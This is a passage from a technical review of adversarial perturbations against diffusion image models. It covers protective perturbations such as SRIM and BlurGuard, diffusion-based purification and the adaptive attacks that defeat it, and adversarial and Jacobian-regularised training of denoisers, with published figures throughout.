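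Computing the perturbation on a smaller copy protects the picture at some sizes but not others. If the editor shrinks the picture more than expected, the useful patterns become too fine and disappear. If it shrinks the picture less, the patterns become coarser relative to the editor's working resolution and may fall outside the frequency band where the editor is most sensitive. Averaging the attack over random sizes helps, but gives too little weight to the largest and smallest sizes.

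When the scale is unknown, the perturbation therefore needs patterns of several sizes. Suppose an editor responds only to frequencies within one octave, a range whose highest frequency is twice its lowest. If s can be anything from 2 to 8, which is two octaves, the perturbation has to cover three octaves. If its power is spread evenly over them, one third always falls in the sensitive range. If s could reach 32, the share would still be one fifth. A perturbation with equal power at all frequencies keeps only 1/64 of its power at s = 8 and about 1/1,000 at s = 32.

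SRIM, the method that Guo and colleagues propose, applies this idea in three steps:

1. It chooses several sizes that cover the likely range. A 12-megapixel photograph gets six, from s = 1.7 to s = 7.1.
2. Each update uses one of these sizes, with a preference for the one at which the perturbation currently changes the latent least.
3. The update changes the full-size photograph so that the latent of its resized copy moves further from the clean one.

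The main test used 160 photographs and two editing instructions, with a limit of 4/255. The table gives the LPIPS between FLUX.2-klein's edits of clean and protected photographs. Mist was the strongest of the three published methods tested.

| Protection | s = 2 | s = 3 | s = 4 | s = 6 | s = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mist, computed at 1 megapixel | 0.222 | 0.201 | 0.168 | 0.128 | 0.097 |
| Mist, averaged over sizes | 0.323 | 0.319 | 0.307 | 0.274 | 0.192 |
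| SRIM's loss, averaged over sizes | 0.473 | 0.494 | 0.518 | 0.502 | 0.382 |
| SRIM | 0.463 | 0.487 | 0.514 | 0.515 | 0.466 |

Much of SRIM's advantage over Mist comes from its loss, which pushes the latent away from its original value without aiming for a target. The choice of sizes matters mainly at s = 8. In a smaller test, a nearly even choice among the fixed sizes worked as well as favouring the weakest one (a worst-case LPIPS of 0.406 against 0.398), so the benefit seems to come from giving the extreme sizes enough weight.

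SRIM attacks only the image encoder, so its results are not direct evidence about U-Net features. Targeting the encoder has a practical advantage, though, because three FLUX.2 editors share one, and the same protected photographs worked on all of them. On the largest editor, the worst-case LPIPS was 0.386, compared with 0.166 for the best published method.

Compression weakened SRIM more than resizing did. In the smaller test, saving the resized picture as a JPEG at quality 75 lowered SRIM's worst-case LPIPS from 0.398 to 0.150. Adding random noise of 8/255 before compression lowered it to 0.077, compared with 0.053 to 0.070 for the published methods. A perturbation that survives every likely change of size can therefore still lose most of its effect to added noise and JPEG compression.

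### Matching the picture's own spectrum

*BlurGuard* (Kim, Nam and colleagues, 2025) starts from how easily an image-cleaning tool can distinguish a perturbation from the image. Natural images have little power at high frequencies, so a faint fine pattern can stand out there. If an image's power at frequency f is 100/f², adding a perturbation with power 0.01 at every frequency raises the power by 0.01 per cent at f = 1 but doubles it at f = 100.

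BlurGuard measures the mismatch as the largest relative change in any frequency band:

L_freq = max over bands b of |log(Ŝ_b / S_b)|

S_b is the average power of the original picture in band b, and Ŝ_b is that of the protected picture. To reduce the mismatch between them, the method divides the picture into regions, such as an animal and its background, and chooses a separate blur strength for the perturbation in each. Regions where fine detail barely alters the overall spectrum can keep a sharper perturbation. The method then optimises the perturbation to push the image encoder's latent towards zero while keeping L_freq low.

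The main test used 80 ImageNet pictures, image-to-image editing with Stable Diffusion 1.4, and a perturbation limit of 16/255. For each picture, Kim and colleagues tried seven cleaning methods, from JPEG compression to diffusion purification, and recorded the result where the protection performed worst. The table gives the Fréchet inception distance of the edits, and higher values mean more disruption.

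| Method | Before cleaning | After cleaning | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard | 202.0 | 92.2 | 46% |
| AdvDM | 255.6 | 98.3 | 38% |
| Mist | 233.7 | 91.0 | 39% |
| Xue and colleagues' shortened gradient | 189.0 | 91.5 | 48% |
| BlurGuard | 116.2 | 107.9 | 93% |

BlurGuard loses little of its effect to cleaning, but its effect before cleaning is less than half of AdvDM's, so the share it keeps makes it look stronger than it is. After cleaning, it leads AdvDM by about 10 per cent. Its lead was larger in other tasks, such as face inpainting, where its distance was 163 against 134 for the next-best method.

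Blur alone helps the attack survive cleaning. With the spectrum penalty in place, increasing a fixed blur from 0 to 0.5 to 1 pixel raised the distance after cleaning from 66 to 80 to 94. Letting the blur vary between regions raised it to 108.

The same approach worked with other attack losses. Adding it to Mist, which attacks both the encoder and the denoiser, raised the distance after cleaning from 91 to 138, but adding it to AdvDM raised it only from 98 to 102. AdvDM may have gained less because, at least for Gaussian data and an ideal denoiser, the noise-prediction error favours fine patterns, which blurring removes. Kim and colleagues did not test this explanation.

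### Fragile or visible

Fine patterns are harder to see than coarse ones but easier to remove. AntiPure favors fine patterns, and by one version of LPIPS its pictures differed from the originals by 0.139 on CelebA-HQ, compared with 0.147 to 0.202 for four earlier methods. Yang and colleagues attribute the smaller difference to the method's frequency term, which leaves coarse structure alone.

A drawback of coarse patterns is that a change that survives resizing for the editor also survives it for a person viewing the photograph on a small screen. At full resolution, SRIM's perturbation was similar in size to those of the published methods by peak signal-to-noise ratio, which depends only on the average squared change (38.0 decibels, against 38.6 to 39.3). But when the original and protected photographs were both reduced to one megapixel, they differed more for SRIM, with an LPIPS of 0.207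 against 0.067 to 0.153 for the others.

A fair comparison should therefore fix the visibility as well as the limit per colour value. At an LPIPS of 0.10 between original and protected photographs, SRIM still had a larger worst-case effect on the edits than the best published method (0.341 compared with 0.159). Coarse patterns may therefore have enough effect to justify their visibility, although SRIM's different loss also contributes to this result.

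BlurGuard's ablation shows a similar trade-off. Without the spectrum penalty, the distance after cleaning was slightly higher (114 against 108), but the structural similarity between original and protected pictures fell from 0.93 to 0.69. The penalty makes the perturbation less visible without making it more effective. Lowering the perturbation limit to 4/255 instead of using the penalty raised the similarity to 0.91 but cut the distance to 29.

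Software can detect perturbations that people can barely see. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (Martin, Chan and Ma, 2025) examines two tools for artists, Glaze and Nightshade. Glaze shifts a picture's features towards another art style. Nightshade shifts them towards an unrelated concept, so that a model trained on altered pictures of dogs might learn to associate the word "dog" with cats. Both leave the picture looking much the same to people.

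The analysis combined frequency spectra with tests of the features inside a detection and purification network. Both tools shifted energy along the directions that already dominated the picture's spectrum, rather than spreading their changes across it like random noise. The changes remained closely tied to the picture's content. They were also regular enough to detect consistently, and applying one tool after the other made them easier to detect.

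This finding points to a limit of BlurGuard's criterion, L_freq, which averages power over all directions at each frequency and so does not change when energy moves from one direction to another at the same frequency. A perturbation could satisfy it and still have a regular structure that a trained detector recognises. Changes that follow the picture's own edges resemble the patterns that Kadkhodaie and colleagues found denoisers preserve, so they may be easy to detect but still difficult for an ordinary denoiser to remove. Martin and colleagues did not measure which parts of the spectrum survive denoising.

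### Are feature-level losses better than output-level ones?

At an equal budget, the most effective loss depends on the model and the task. In Shih and colleagues' ablation on a pixel-space model, a loss on the middle block disrupted edits about four times as much as the noise-prediction error did. In Tang and colleagues' ablation on a latent model, the noise-prediction error was much stronger than the attention losses, and combining them worked best.

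Three differences could explain this contrast. Fine-tuning minimises the noise-prediction error, so an attack that raises this error interferes directly with what the model is learning. The gradient in a latent model also passes through the vulnerable image encoder, which can turn even a crude objective into a harmful perturbation. Editing with a pixel-space model involves neither fine-tuning nor an image encoder, so an attack there depends more on finding patterns that disturb the U-Net itself. The two ablations also target different layers, and attention outputs may be a worse target than the middle block.

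Feature-based attacks transfer to unseen models, but the experiments do not show that the feature loss is responsible. When Tang and colleagues computed perturbations on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with their full method, 81 per cent of the pictures generated by version 2.1 had no detectable face, against 9 per cent for Anti-DreamBooth. The full method also averages over 25 timesteps, which could account for much of the gap. When transferred from a version 1.5 inpainting model to version 2.0, Anti-Inpainting scored 0.565 and DiffusionGuard 0.550, a lead about as small as on the original model. SDA kept most of its advantage over random noise when transferred from version 2.0 to version 1.5, but He and colleagues did not compare it with other attacks in that setting. The two inpainting models share an architecture, so transfer between them is a fairly easy test.

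The evidence is weakest on whether attacks survive processing. *Anti-Inpainting* reports better results than earlier methods after JPEG compression, resizing and reduced colour depth. It suggests that coarse, meaningful changes to the features persist when fine detail is lost. SDA also performed best in its comparisons after added noise, cropping and compression. Neither paper tests an output-level loss under otherwise identical conditions, and BlurGuard's results show that changing the frequency content can improve survival without changing the target. An experiment could separate the effects of target and frequency content by testing each type of loss with both a fine and a coarse perturbation, making all four combinations equally visible, and measuring the edits before and after the same processing.

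## How well do denoisers remove adversarial perturbations, and can they be hardened?

Purification works well against perturbations computed without taking it into account, but much less well against attackers who know about it. The best-known purifier had a reported accuracy of 71 per cent under attack on CIFAR-10. Attacks using exact gradients later reduced this to 43 per cent, and a coarse perturbation has reduced it to zero. Training a denoiser to ignore small changes in its input makes it more stable, but its images lose detail because a good denoiser has to respond strongly to some changes.

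### Purification step by step

*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) introduced the standard method, DiffPure. It uses an already trained diffusion model and leaves the classifier as it is:

1. Choose a timestep t*, usually a low one.
2. Add noise to the incoming picture x, which may contain a perturbation, to get αₜ x + σₜ ε at t = t*.
3. Run the usual denoising steps from t* down to a clean picture.
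4. Pass this picture to the classifier.

The result varies between runs because each run draws new noise. According to the paper's analysis, the noise must be strong enough to remove the perturbation but weak enough to preserve the picture's content. *LightPure* (2024), which adapts purification to mobile devices, reports that 7.5 to 15 per cent of the timesteps is enough, depending on the dataset. Under Ho and colleagues' schedule, this means timesteps 75 to 150, where the noise-to-signal ratio (σₜ/αₜ) is 0.26 to 0.52.

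A formula that Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, quote from earlier work shows where the compromise comes from. The probability that purification turns x into a picture x̂ is proportional to

p(x̂) exp(−αₜ² ‖x̂ − x‖² / (2σₜ²))

where p is the probability density of natural pictures. The purifier therefore favours pictures that are both natural and close to its input. Suppose every value of a 32×32 colour picture has moved by 8/255. At αₜ² = 0.9, the distance term favours the perturbed picture over the original by a factor of e⁵⁴, and the density p has to favour the original by more than that. At αₜ² = 0.5 the factor is only e⁶, and at 0.1 it is about 2.

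More noise also makes it easier for the purifier to replace real content with something new. If another natural picture differs from the input by 0.5 in every value of an 8×8 patch, the distance term makes it less likely by a factor of e²¹⁶ at αₜ² = 0.9, but only about 14 at the noisier αₜ² = 0.1.

### Which perturbations does the noise hide?

The spatial scale of a perturbation matters as much as its size. On the −1 to 1 scale, a change of 8/255 is 0.063. At αₜ² = 0.9, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.33 relative to the picture, about five times the change in a single pixel. Averaging over a 16×16 block reduces that standard deviation to 0.021. But a perturbation that brightens the whole block by 0.063 still raises the average by 0.063, three times the remaining noise.

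The table gives this ratio of perturbation to noise for one colour channel. Values well below 1 mean that the noise hides the shift.

| Area that shifts uniformly | αₜ² = 0.9 | αₜ² = 0.5 | αₜ² = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pixel | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 4×4 block | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| 16×16 block | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.33 |
| 64×64 block | 12 | 4.0 | 1.3 |

An ideal denoiser removes a fine perturbation, such as a checkerboard of +0.063 and −0.063, because photographs contain very little of that pattern. The noise alone does not explain the removal, since a detector that knew the pattern could find the checkerboard in the noise as easily as a uniform shift of the same size. In the Gaussian example, the clean estimate at αₜ² = 0.9 keeps 99.9 per cent of a coarse pattern with variance 100 but 8 per cent of a fine one with variance 0.01.

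Light noise therefore removes fine perturbations but leaves coarse ones. Heavier noise hides coarser perturbations but also erases image content, as the earlier table of recovered frequencies shows. These results hold for an ideal denoiser of Gaussian data. A trained network may preserve additional patterns, such as the superfluous waves that Kadkhodaie and colleagues found around a disk.

*DiffAttack* (2023) measured this tradeoff on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on clean pictures fell as t* rose, while accuracy under attack was highest at a moderate t*. The paper's explanation is that too much noise spoils the picture, and too little makes it easier for the attacker to compute gradients. Part of the measured robustness may therefore depend on gradients being hard to compute, and may disappear when attackers get better ones.

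### Methods that use scale or location

DiffPure applies one noise level to every picture and every region. Several later methods are more selective, or repeat a light treatment.

GrIDPure purifies overlapping tiles of a protected picture with little noise and repeats the process. Xue and Chen's PDM-Pure uses DeepFloyd IF, a much stronger pixel-space model. It shrinks the protected picture to 256×256 and 64×64 pixels, adds a little noise to the larger copy, and denoises it with the smaller copy as a guide. Another stage of the model then enlarges the result.

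Xue and Chen compared treatments on pictures with perturbations of up to 16/255. The table gives the Fréchet inception distance of the edited pictures. This was 166 for unprotected pictures, so a value near that means the treatment has removed the protection.

| Treatment before editing | AdvDM | PhotoGuard | Mist |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 297 | 375 | 372 |
| JPEG compression | 296 | 359 | 351 |
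| Cropping and resizing | 210 | 295 | 289 |
| Purification with a latent model | 300 | 385 | 380 |
| GrIDPure | 200 | 220 | 230 |

PDM-Pure reduced the distance for AdvDM to 161. Purification with a latent model did not help, which is consistent with the image encoder distorting the picture before it reaches the denoiser. Xue and Chen attribute GrIDPure's weaker results to its weaker diffusion model.

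Unlike Yang and colleagues' AntiPure, none of these perturbations was designed to withstand purification. Coarse perturbations could also be a problem for PDM-Pure, because a coarse enough pattern survives shrinking to 64×64 pixels and enters the guide. Xue and Chen did not test this.

*Divide and Conquer* (Pei, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) varies the noise by location. It uses the classifier's activations to find the regions that most influence the classifier's decision, then adds strong noise there and weak noise elsewhere. At high timesteps, the diffusion model redraws only the strongly noised regions, as in inpainting, while the rest of the image receives noise that matches the current timestep. Once the timestep reaches the weaker noise level, the model denoises the whole image as usual.

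The paper reports a substantial lead over most earlier defences, but its strongest attacks used a surrogate gradient, computed from a denoising process with fewer, longer steps. The lead might shrink against attacks that use exact gradients. An attacker could also try to change the activations so that the strong noise falls in the wrong places.

Other methods adapt to the whole picture or to its spectrum. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) chooses t* for each picture based on the length of the score vector at a reference timestep. DiffPure is the special case where t* does not depend on that length. *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (2025) keeps part of the input's amplitude spectrum (how strong each wave pattern is) and phase spectrum (where its peaks lie). This protects image content,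 but any retained part of the spectrum can also carry a perturbation.

Another approach, randomised smoothing, provides a mathematical guarantee. The defender adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and takes the most common answer. If a noisy copy gets this answer with probability p, no perturbation of Euclidean length below σΦ⁻¹(p) can change it, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the defence classifies correctly with a guarantee against all perturbations up to a given length.

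On a 0 to 1 pixel scale, σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9 guarantee protection against perturbations up to a length of 0.32. A change of 8/255 in every value of a CIFAR-10 picture has a length of 1.74. To cover it, the defender would need σ = 0.75 even with p = 0.99, and that much noise makes the picture hard to classify. *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Jeong and Shin, 2023) eases this trade-off by choosing among several noise levels for each picture and using one diffusion model to denoise at all of them. "Multi-scale" here refers to noise levels, not to the resolution levels of a U-Net. Kassis and colleagues point out that such guarantees cover only small perturbations and require thousands of noisy copies per picture.

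### Attacks that know about the purifier

An adaptive attack has to compute a gradient through both the classifier and the purifier. The purifier's randomness makes this difficult, because a perturbation that works with one noise sample may fail with the next. Attackers therefore average the gradient over many samples, a technique called expectation over transformation (EOT).

Memory is the other obstacle, as it is in other attacks on a whole chain of denoising steps. One shortcut, BPDA, runs the real purifier forwards but computes the gradient as if the purifier returned its input unchanged. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds this reasonable for JPEG compression or blurring, which leave most of a picture's structure intact. Diffusion purifiers make larger, structured changes even to clean pictures, so the approximation is poor.

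Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, compute the exact gradient instead. Like DIA, their attack saves memory by recomputing each step, which roughly doubles the computing time. They attacked DiffPure on 510 CIFAR-10 pictures with a perturbation limit of 8/255, averaging each gradient over 20 noise samples. Without an attack, the classifier was 93 per cent accurate on purified pictures.

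| Gradient used by the attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| BPDA | 86.1% |
| Approximation in the original DiffPure evaluation | 70.6% |
| DiffAttack, rechecked by Du and colleagues | 61.6% |
| Exact gradient | 42.8% |

The 70.6 per cent comes from the original DiffPure paper, while the other figures average the classifier's outputs over 50 purifications of each picture, so the comparison is not perfectly controlled. Still, the gap between BPDA and the exact gradient is too large for the averaging to explain. A purifier using Ho and colleagues' type of sampler did worse than DiffPure, at 35.3 per cent.

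The pattern was similar on ImageNet with a perturbation limit of 4/255. Accuracy under attack was 22 per cent for one classifier and 34 per cent for another, compared with 40.9 and 44.4 per cent in the original evaluation. Du and colleagues used only 100 ImageNet images, so their accuracy figures are less precise.

The denoiser's training data also affects robustness. When Du and colleagues purified CIFAR-10 pictures with a model trained on photographs of food, accuracy under attack fell to 7.7 per cent, but accuracy on clean pictures was still 82.8 per cent. A model trained on a mixture of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet pictures reached 37.9 per cent under attack. This fits the formula for the purified picture, in which the density of natural pictures has to outweigh the closeness of the perturbed input.

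### Repeated attempts and coarse perturbations

Averaging over 50 purifications can understate the risk to a system that purifies each upload once. If a perturbed picture fools the classifier in 10 per cent of runs, averaging will usually give the correct class, but an attacker who submits the picture ten times has a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

Kassis and colleagues therefore count a picture as robust only if the classifier classifies it correctly after each of several purifications. They also corrected errors in earlier gradient code, such as small mismatches between the timesteps in the forward and backward passes. Accuracy under attack then fell below 17.19 per cent. *Keep It Real* (2025) reported a similar result in a much smaller experiment on 64 pictures, with worst-case accuracy of 14.1 per cent after 100 attack steps. Its purifier used only nine denoising steps,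 but the attack still took two days on two large graphics processors.

Classifying several purified copies and taking a majority vote restores some robustness. Kassis and colleagues explain that ordinary attacks make large changes to individual pixels, which the random noise tends to dilute. They instead adapted an image watermark-removal method that produces low-frequency perturbations, in which neighbouring pixels change together. This attack reduced accuracy to about zero, even with majority voting.

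*TARO* (2026) repeated this low-frequency attack on CIFAR-10. The attack reduced accuracy to 0.0 per cent for both a DiffPure-style purifier and a single denoising step, while the paper's own defence remained substantially more robust. The attack limits perceptual difference rather than the change per colour value, so the results are not directly comparable with those at 8/255. Its success still matches the block calculation, in which coarse shifts stand out from light noise and the denoiser keeps them as part of the picture.

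Kassis and colleagues also prove that an adaptive attack changes the distribution of purified pictures, which means that it acts through the denoiser and does not merely survive purification. Their proof treats the attack as changing the denoiser's parameters, although in reality the parameters stay fixed and only the network's inputs change. The theorem therefore shows how an attack can work, but experiments are needed to measure how vulnerable a particular denoiser is.

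*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) attributes much of the defence's strength to randomness. Purifiers do poorly in its test when the attacker knows the exact noise they will use, and the paper concludes that purification mostly prevents an attacker from finding an effective attack direction and does little to remove the perturbation. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* supports part of this conclusion. Its maps of how defences respond to small changes show that purification rarely restores the original response and more often smooths perturbations into one consistent direction.

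This is consistent with PDM-Pure's success on protected images. Those perturbations targeted an image editor, whereas the classifier attacks search for perturbations that the purifier fails to remove.

Even an attack that uses exact gradients can overstate a purifier's robustness if it stops early. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests purifiers on web pages that AI agents read as images. When the attack on 20 web-shop pages was extended to 180 steps, accuracy fell by only 2.5 percentage points with one purifier but by 15 with another. In a further check on ten pages, accuracy was still 30 and 35 per cent when every colour value could change by up to 128/255. Changes that large can turn a page uniformly grey, so these scores may partly reflect lucky guesses or an attack that is still too weak.

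### Training the noise prediction to move

If attacks act through the denoiser, an obvious next step is to harden it. Adversarial training hardens classifiers by training them on perturbed pictures with the correct labels. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* proposes a version for purifiers, which trains the denoiser on adversarial perturbations reshaped to resemble Gaussian noise. It reports better robustness across several purifiers and attacks.

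*What is Adversarial Training for Diffusion Models?* (Briglia, Mirza and colleagues, 2025) argues that a denoiser needs a different rule from a classifier. Suppose αₜ² = 0.75 and σₜ = 0.5, and the network predicts noise of 0.4 for a noisy value of 1.0. The clean estimate is (1.0 − 0.5 × 0.4)/0.866 = 0.92. A perturbation then raises the noisy value to 1.1. If the predicted noise stays at 0.4, the clean estimate rises to 1.04 and contains the whole perturbation. If the predicted noise rises to 0.6, the clean estimate stays at 0.92.

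The noise prediction therefore has to move with the input, a property called equivariance. Training adds a second term to the usual loss:

L = ‖ε̂(xₜ, t) − ε‖² + λₜ ‖ε̂(xₜ + σₜδ, t) − (ε̂(xₜ, t) + δ)‖²

Here δ is a perturbation of the noise and λₜ sets the strength of the term. To find δ, the method starts at a random point and takes one gradient step that increases the change in the noise prediction. The permitted size of δ shrinks as the noise level falls, so that the perturbation does not overwhelm a nearly clean image.

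This rule requires the clean estimate to stay fixed when the input is perturbed, just as the familiar rule for classifiers requires their output to stay fixed. For small perturbations, the second term pushes the Jacobian of the clean estimate towards zero. An ideal denoiser's estimate already barely responds to fine patterns that are rare in photographs. But it should respond to changes in patterns that belong to the image, and for those patterns the second term works against accurate denoising.

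The published results show both the benefit and the drawback. In *Why Adversarially Train Diffusion Models?*, Briglia, Mirza and colleagues (2026) trained models on clean pictures and on datasets in which 90 per cent of the pictures contained Gaussian noise of size 0.2. The table gives the Fréchet inception distances between the generated pictures and clean ones.

| Training data | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
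|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 7.2 | 28.7 |
| CIFAR-10, noisy | 102.7 | 24.8 |
| CelebA faces, clean | 3.5 | 19.8 |
| CelebA faces, noisy | 96.0 | 16.5 |
| LSUN bedrooms, clean | 9.9 | 57.1 |
| LSUN bedrooms, noisy | 95.9 | 44.3 |

Adversarial training helps greatly when most of the data are noisy but makes images considerably worse when the data are clean. Briglia and colleagues describe the images as smoother, with less fine detail and less background clutter. Training also takes about 2.5 times as long. Copying classifier training directly, by requiring the noise prediction to stay fixed, gave far worse results, with a distance of 357 on CIFAR-10.

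The choice of perturbation also matters. On CIFAR-10 with noise of size 0.1, the distance was 24.7 with adversarial δ and 79.2 with random δ. Adversarial training also worked better than ordinary training when sampling was faster. With 300 steps instead of 1,000, the distance was 37.9 for adversarial training and 224.4 for ordinary training.

To test robustness, the team perturbed the noisy image at some of the 1,000 sampling steps. With 250 steps perturbed, the distance was 49.8 with ordinary training and 19.3 with adversarial training. With 500, the distances were 131.7 and 52.0. The gap remained when the attack took several gradient steps and averaged them over five noise samples.

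These attacks disturb the generation of new images, so they do not test whether the hardened model would purify a perturbed picture better or resist a protective perturbation. If it did both, classifier operators would benefit and artists would lose some of their protection.

AdvDM's loss rises even when a denoiser removes the perturbation, so a hardened model could look vulnerable when judged by this loss even though its clean estimate hardly changes.

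### Damping some responses and strengthening others

Graikos and colleagues found that better image generators have larger leading eigenvalues, which is a problem for any method that makes a denoiser less sensitive. Their experiments with Jacobian regularisation, published in September 2026, suggest that the direction of the sensitivity is what matters.

The method trains a model f that predicts the clean image, and asks it to denoise a slightly displaced input as well:

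L = ‖f(xₜ) − x₀‖² + τ ‖f(xₜ + hv) − x₀‖²

The vector v is the direction of the displacement, h is its size, and τ sets the weight of the second term. Let r = f(xₜ) − x₀ be the model's error and J the Jacobian of its clean estimate. For a small displacement, the second term is about τ‖r + hJv‖². The choice of v determines what it does to J:

- If v is random with a mean of zero, the average contains the penalty τh²‖Jv‖², which damps responses in all directions.
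- If v = −r, the term becomes τ‖r − hJr‖². It is smallest when Jr = r/h, so a small h trains the model to respond strongly along its own error.

The second choice avoids calculating eigenvectors during training. By the covariance formula, an ideal denoiser's error varies most along the leading eigenvectors of the Jacobian, so strengthening the response along the error mainly strengthens it along those eigenvectors.

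The main test used a small transformer that generates 256×256 ImageNet images. The table gives the Fréchet inception distances, computed over 50,000 images generated without guidance.

| Training | Distance |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 59.8 |
| Light damping in random directions | 56.1 |
| Stronger response along the error | 54.4 |
| Both | 52.4 |

Light damping left the ten largest eigenvalues almost unchanged. Damping ten times as strong shrank them when the model used guidance, and image quality fell below that of ordinary training. Graikos and colleagues conclude that a denoiser benefits from responding weakly to irrelevant changes and strongly to changes that reflect how real images vary. The differences were much smaller with strong guidance and only 20 sampling steps, where using both terms lowered the distance from 13.0 to 12.3.

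This eases the conflict between stability and image quality for only some attacks. Fine perturbations in smooth regions lie mostly in directions that a good denoiser should ignore, so light damping could remove them without reducing image quality. Coarse perturbations, or ones that follow an object's contours, lie closer to the leading directions. Damping those directions would harm the images, and strengthening them might help the attacker. These are inferences, because the experiments measured image quality and did not include adversarial attacks.

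If they are correct, a denoiser hardened in this selective way would still be vulnerable to low-frequency attacks like those that defeated DiffPure. One could test this by training a separate denoiser with each of the two regularisers, attacking both with equally visible fine and coarse perturbations, and comparing how far the clean estimates move.

### Using the denoiser to train a classifier

A denoiser can also help make a classifier robust without purifying its inputs. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (February 2026), Huang, Chen and Lin trained a linear classifier for CIFAR-10 on the internal features of diffusion models. They kept the noise fixed so that randomness could not hide any weakness. The classifier withstood small perturbations better than an ordinary network and was less sensitive to high frequencies, but it was much less robust than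 an adversarially trained network.

The features therefore serve as a training aid. While a new classifier trains on perturbed pictures, an extra loss penalizes differences between its features and those of the diffusion model. The diffusion model stays fixed and receives the picture with a small amount of added noise. In U-Nets, such features usually come from upsampling blocks near the middle block.

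Both sides of the comparison in the table use millions of synthetic training images from diffusion models, so the comparison isolates the effect of the features. "Robust" means accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, with perturbations limited to 8/255 for the CIFAR datasets and 4/255 for ImageNet.

| Dataset and classifier | Clean: without features | Clean: with features | Robust: without features | Robust: with features |
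|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 92.4% | 93.2% | 67.3% | 67.9% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 68.3% | 69.9% | 35.7% | 36.3% |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt | 74.4% | 76.3% | 54.3% | 56.4% |
| ImageNet, transformer | 74.7% | 76.9% | 54.9% | 55.5% |

The gains are small but consistent, and training on noisy inputs does not seem to explain them. Huang and colleagues trained a second network of the same kind to classify noisy pictures instead of denoising them, then used its features in the same way. In a CIFAR-10 experiment with one million synthetic pictures, the denoiser's features raised robust accuracy from 63.4 to 64.1 per cent, while the second network's features lowered it to 62.6 per cent. The second network's features also made the classifier more sensitive to middle and high frequencies.

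Another of their tests fits the idea that attacks exploit weak directions. They reduced a robust classifier's features to their main directions of variation, then added the remaining directions back one at a time. Accuracy on clean pictures kept recovering, but accuracy under attack rose and then fell. The less important directions apparently helped the attack more than they helped the classifier.

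This use of the denoiser compares well with purification. The CIFAR-10 WideResNet in the table was 67.9 per cent accurate under attack. In Du and colleagues' evaluation, DiffPure with a classifier of the same architecture was 42.8 per cent accurate under exact-gradient attack. The attacks and test pictures differ, so the gap is only approximate. The trained classifier also runs without the diffusion model, so it avoids the computation needed to purify every picture and has no random denoising to complicate the evaluation.

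## Do the findings hold for transformer denoisers?

Results that follow from the statistics of photographs and Gaussian noise should hold for any accurate denoiser, and most measurements on transformers are consistent with this. Results about the middle block, skip connections and gating between resolution levels are specific to the U-Net, and a transformer that keeps one resolution has no direct counterpart for most of these components. Perturbations computed on U-Net models disrupt transformer models, though usually less than they disrupt other U-Nets. The published tests cannot show how much of this transfer passes through the image encoder and how much through the denoiser.

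### One grid instead of several

A diffusion transformer (DiT) cuts its input into square patches and turns each patch into a token, a list of numbers that the network processes as a unit. Stable Diffusion 1 compresses a picture into a latent with four channels and an eighth of the picture's height and width (*Generative Models*, 2026), so a 512×512 picture becomes a 64×64 latent. A U-Net that halves the latent's height and width three times works on 4,096, 1,024, 256 and then 64 positions before enlarging it again. If a transformer cuts the same latent into 2×2 patches, every layer has 1,024 tokens, and its attention can relate any two of them.

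JiT, the pixel-space transformer from the sampling experiments, works at a single resolution, but one coarser than the picture's. It cuts a 256×256 picture into patches of 16×16 pixels, which gives a 16×16 grid of 256 tokens. For 512×512 pictures, the patches grow to 32×32 pixels and the number of tokens stays the same. Any detail finer than a patch must be encoded in the channels of a single token.

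According to *EditTransfer++* (2026), most text-to-image models initially used U-Nets, and transformers have become prominent more recently. Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5, 2.1 and XL use U-Nets, as does the editor InstructPix2Pix. Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5 and FLUX.1 use transformers, as do the current editors FLUX.1 Kontext, FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image-Edit. The two categories overlap, because some researchers build U-shaped networks out of transformer layers.

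### What carries over

Falck and colleagues' experiments showed that the coarse-to-fine order of generation comes from the data and the noise, and the covariance formula for the Jacobian does not depend on the network's design. Both should therefore apply to an accurate transformer. The smoothing filters that Mahajan and colleagues found in a face transformer are consistent with this. So is DiT's shift in sensitivity toward finer patterns later in generation, although JiT-B did not show that shift.

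Many transformer denoisers predict something other than the noise. Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1 use flow matching, which mixes the image x₀ and noise ε as xₜ = (1 − t)x₀ + tε, with t between 0 and 1, and trains the network to predict the velocity v = ε − x₀. Given the predicted velocity v̂, the estimate of the clean image is xₜ − tv̂ and the predicted noise is xₜ + (1 − t)v̂. For an ideal denoiser, the choice of target makes no difference, since each prediction determines the others.

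Whether a real network predicts the noise or the clean image can make an enormous difference. *The Noise-Transmission Burden of Diffusion Network* (Kang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows this with JiT, whose first layer compresses each patch of 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values to 128 numbers. The other 640 directions never reach the rest of the network. Noise fills all 768 directions equally, so a noise predictor with this first layer misses at least 83 per cent of the noise power, however good its later layers are. Clean images can be closely approximated with far fewer directions. The Fréchet inception distance was 412.11 when the network predicted noise and 9.13 when it predicted the clean image. The noise predictor reached 9.15 when a suitably scaled copy of the noisy input was added to its output, so that the network itself had to supply only the clean image. The finest skip connections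 of a U-Net plausibly help in a similar way, by carrying the noise past the narrow part of the network.

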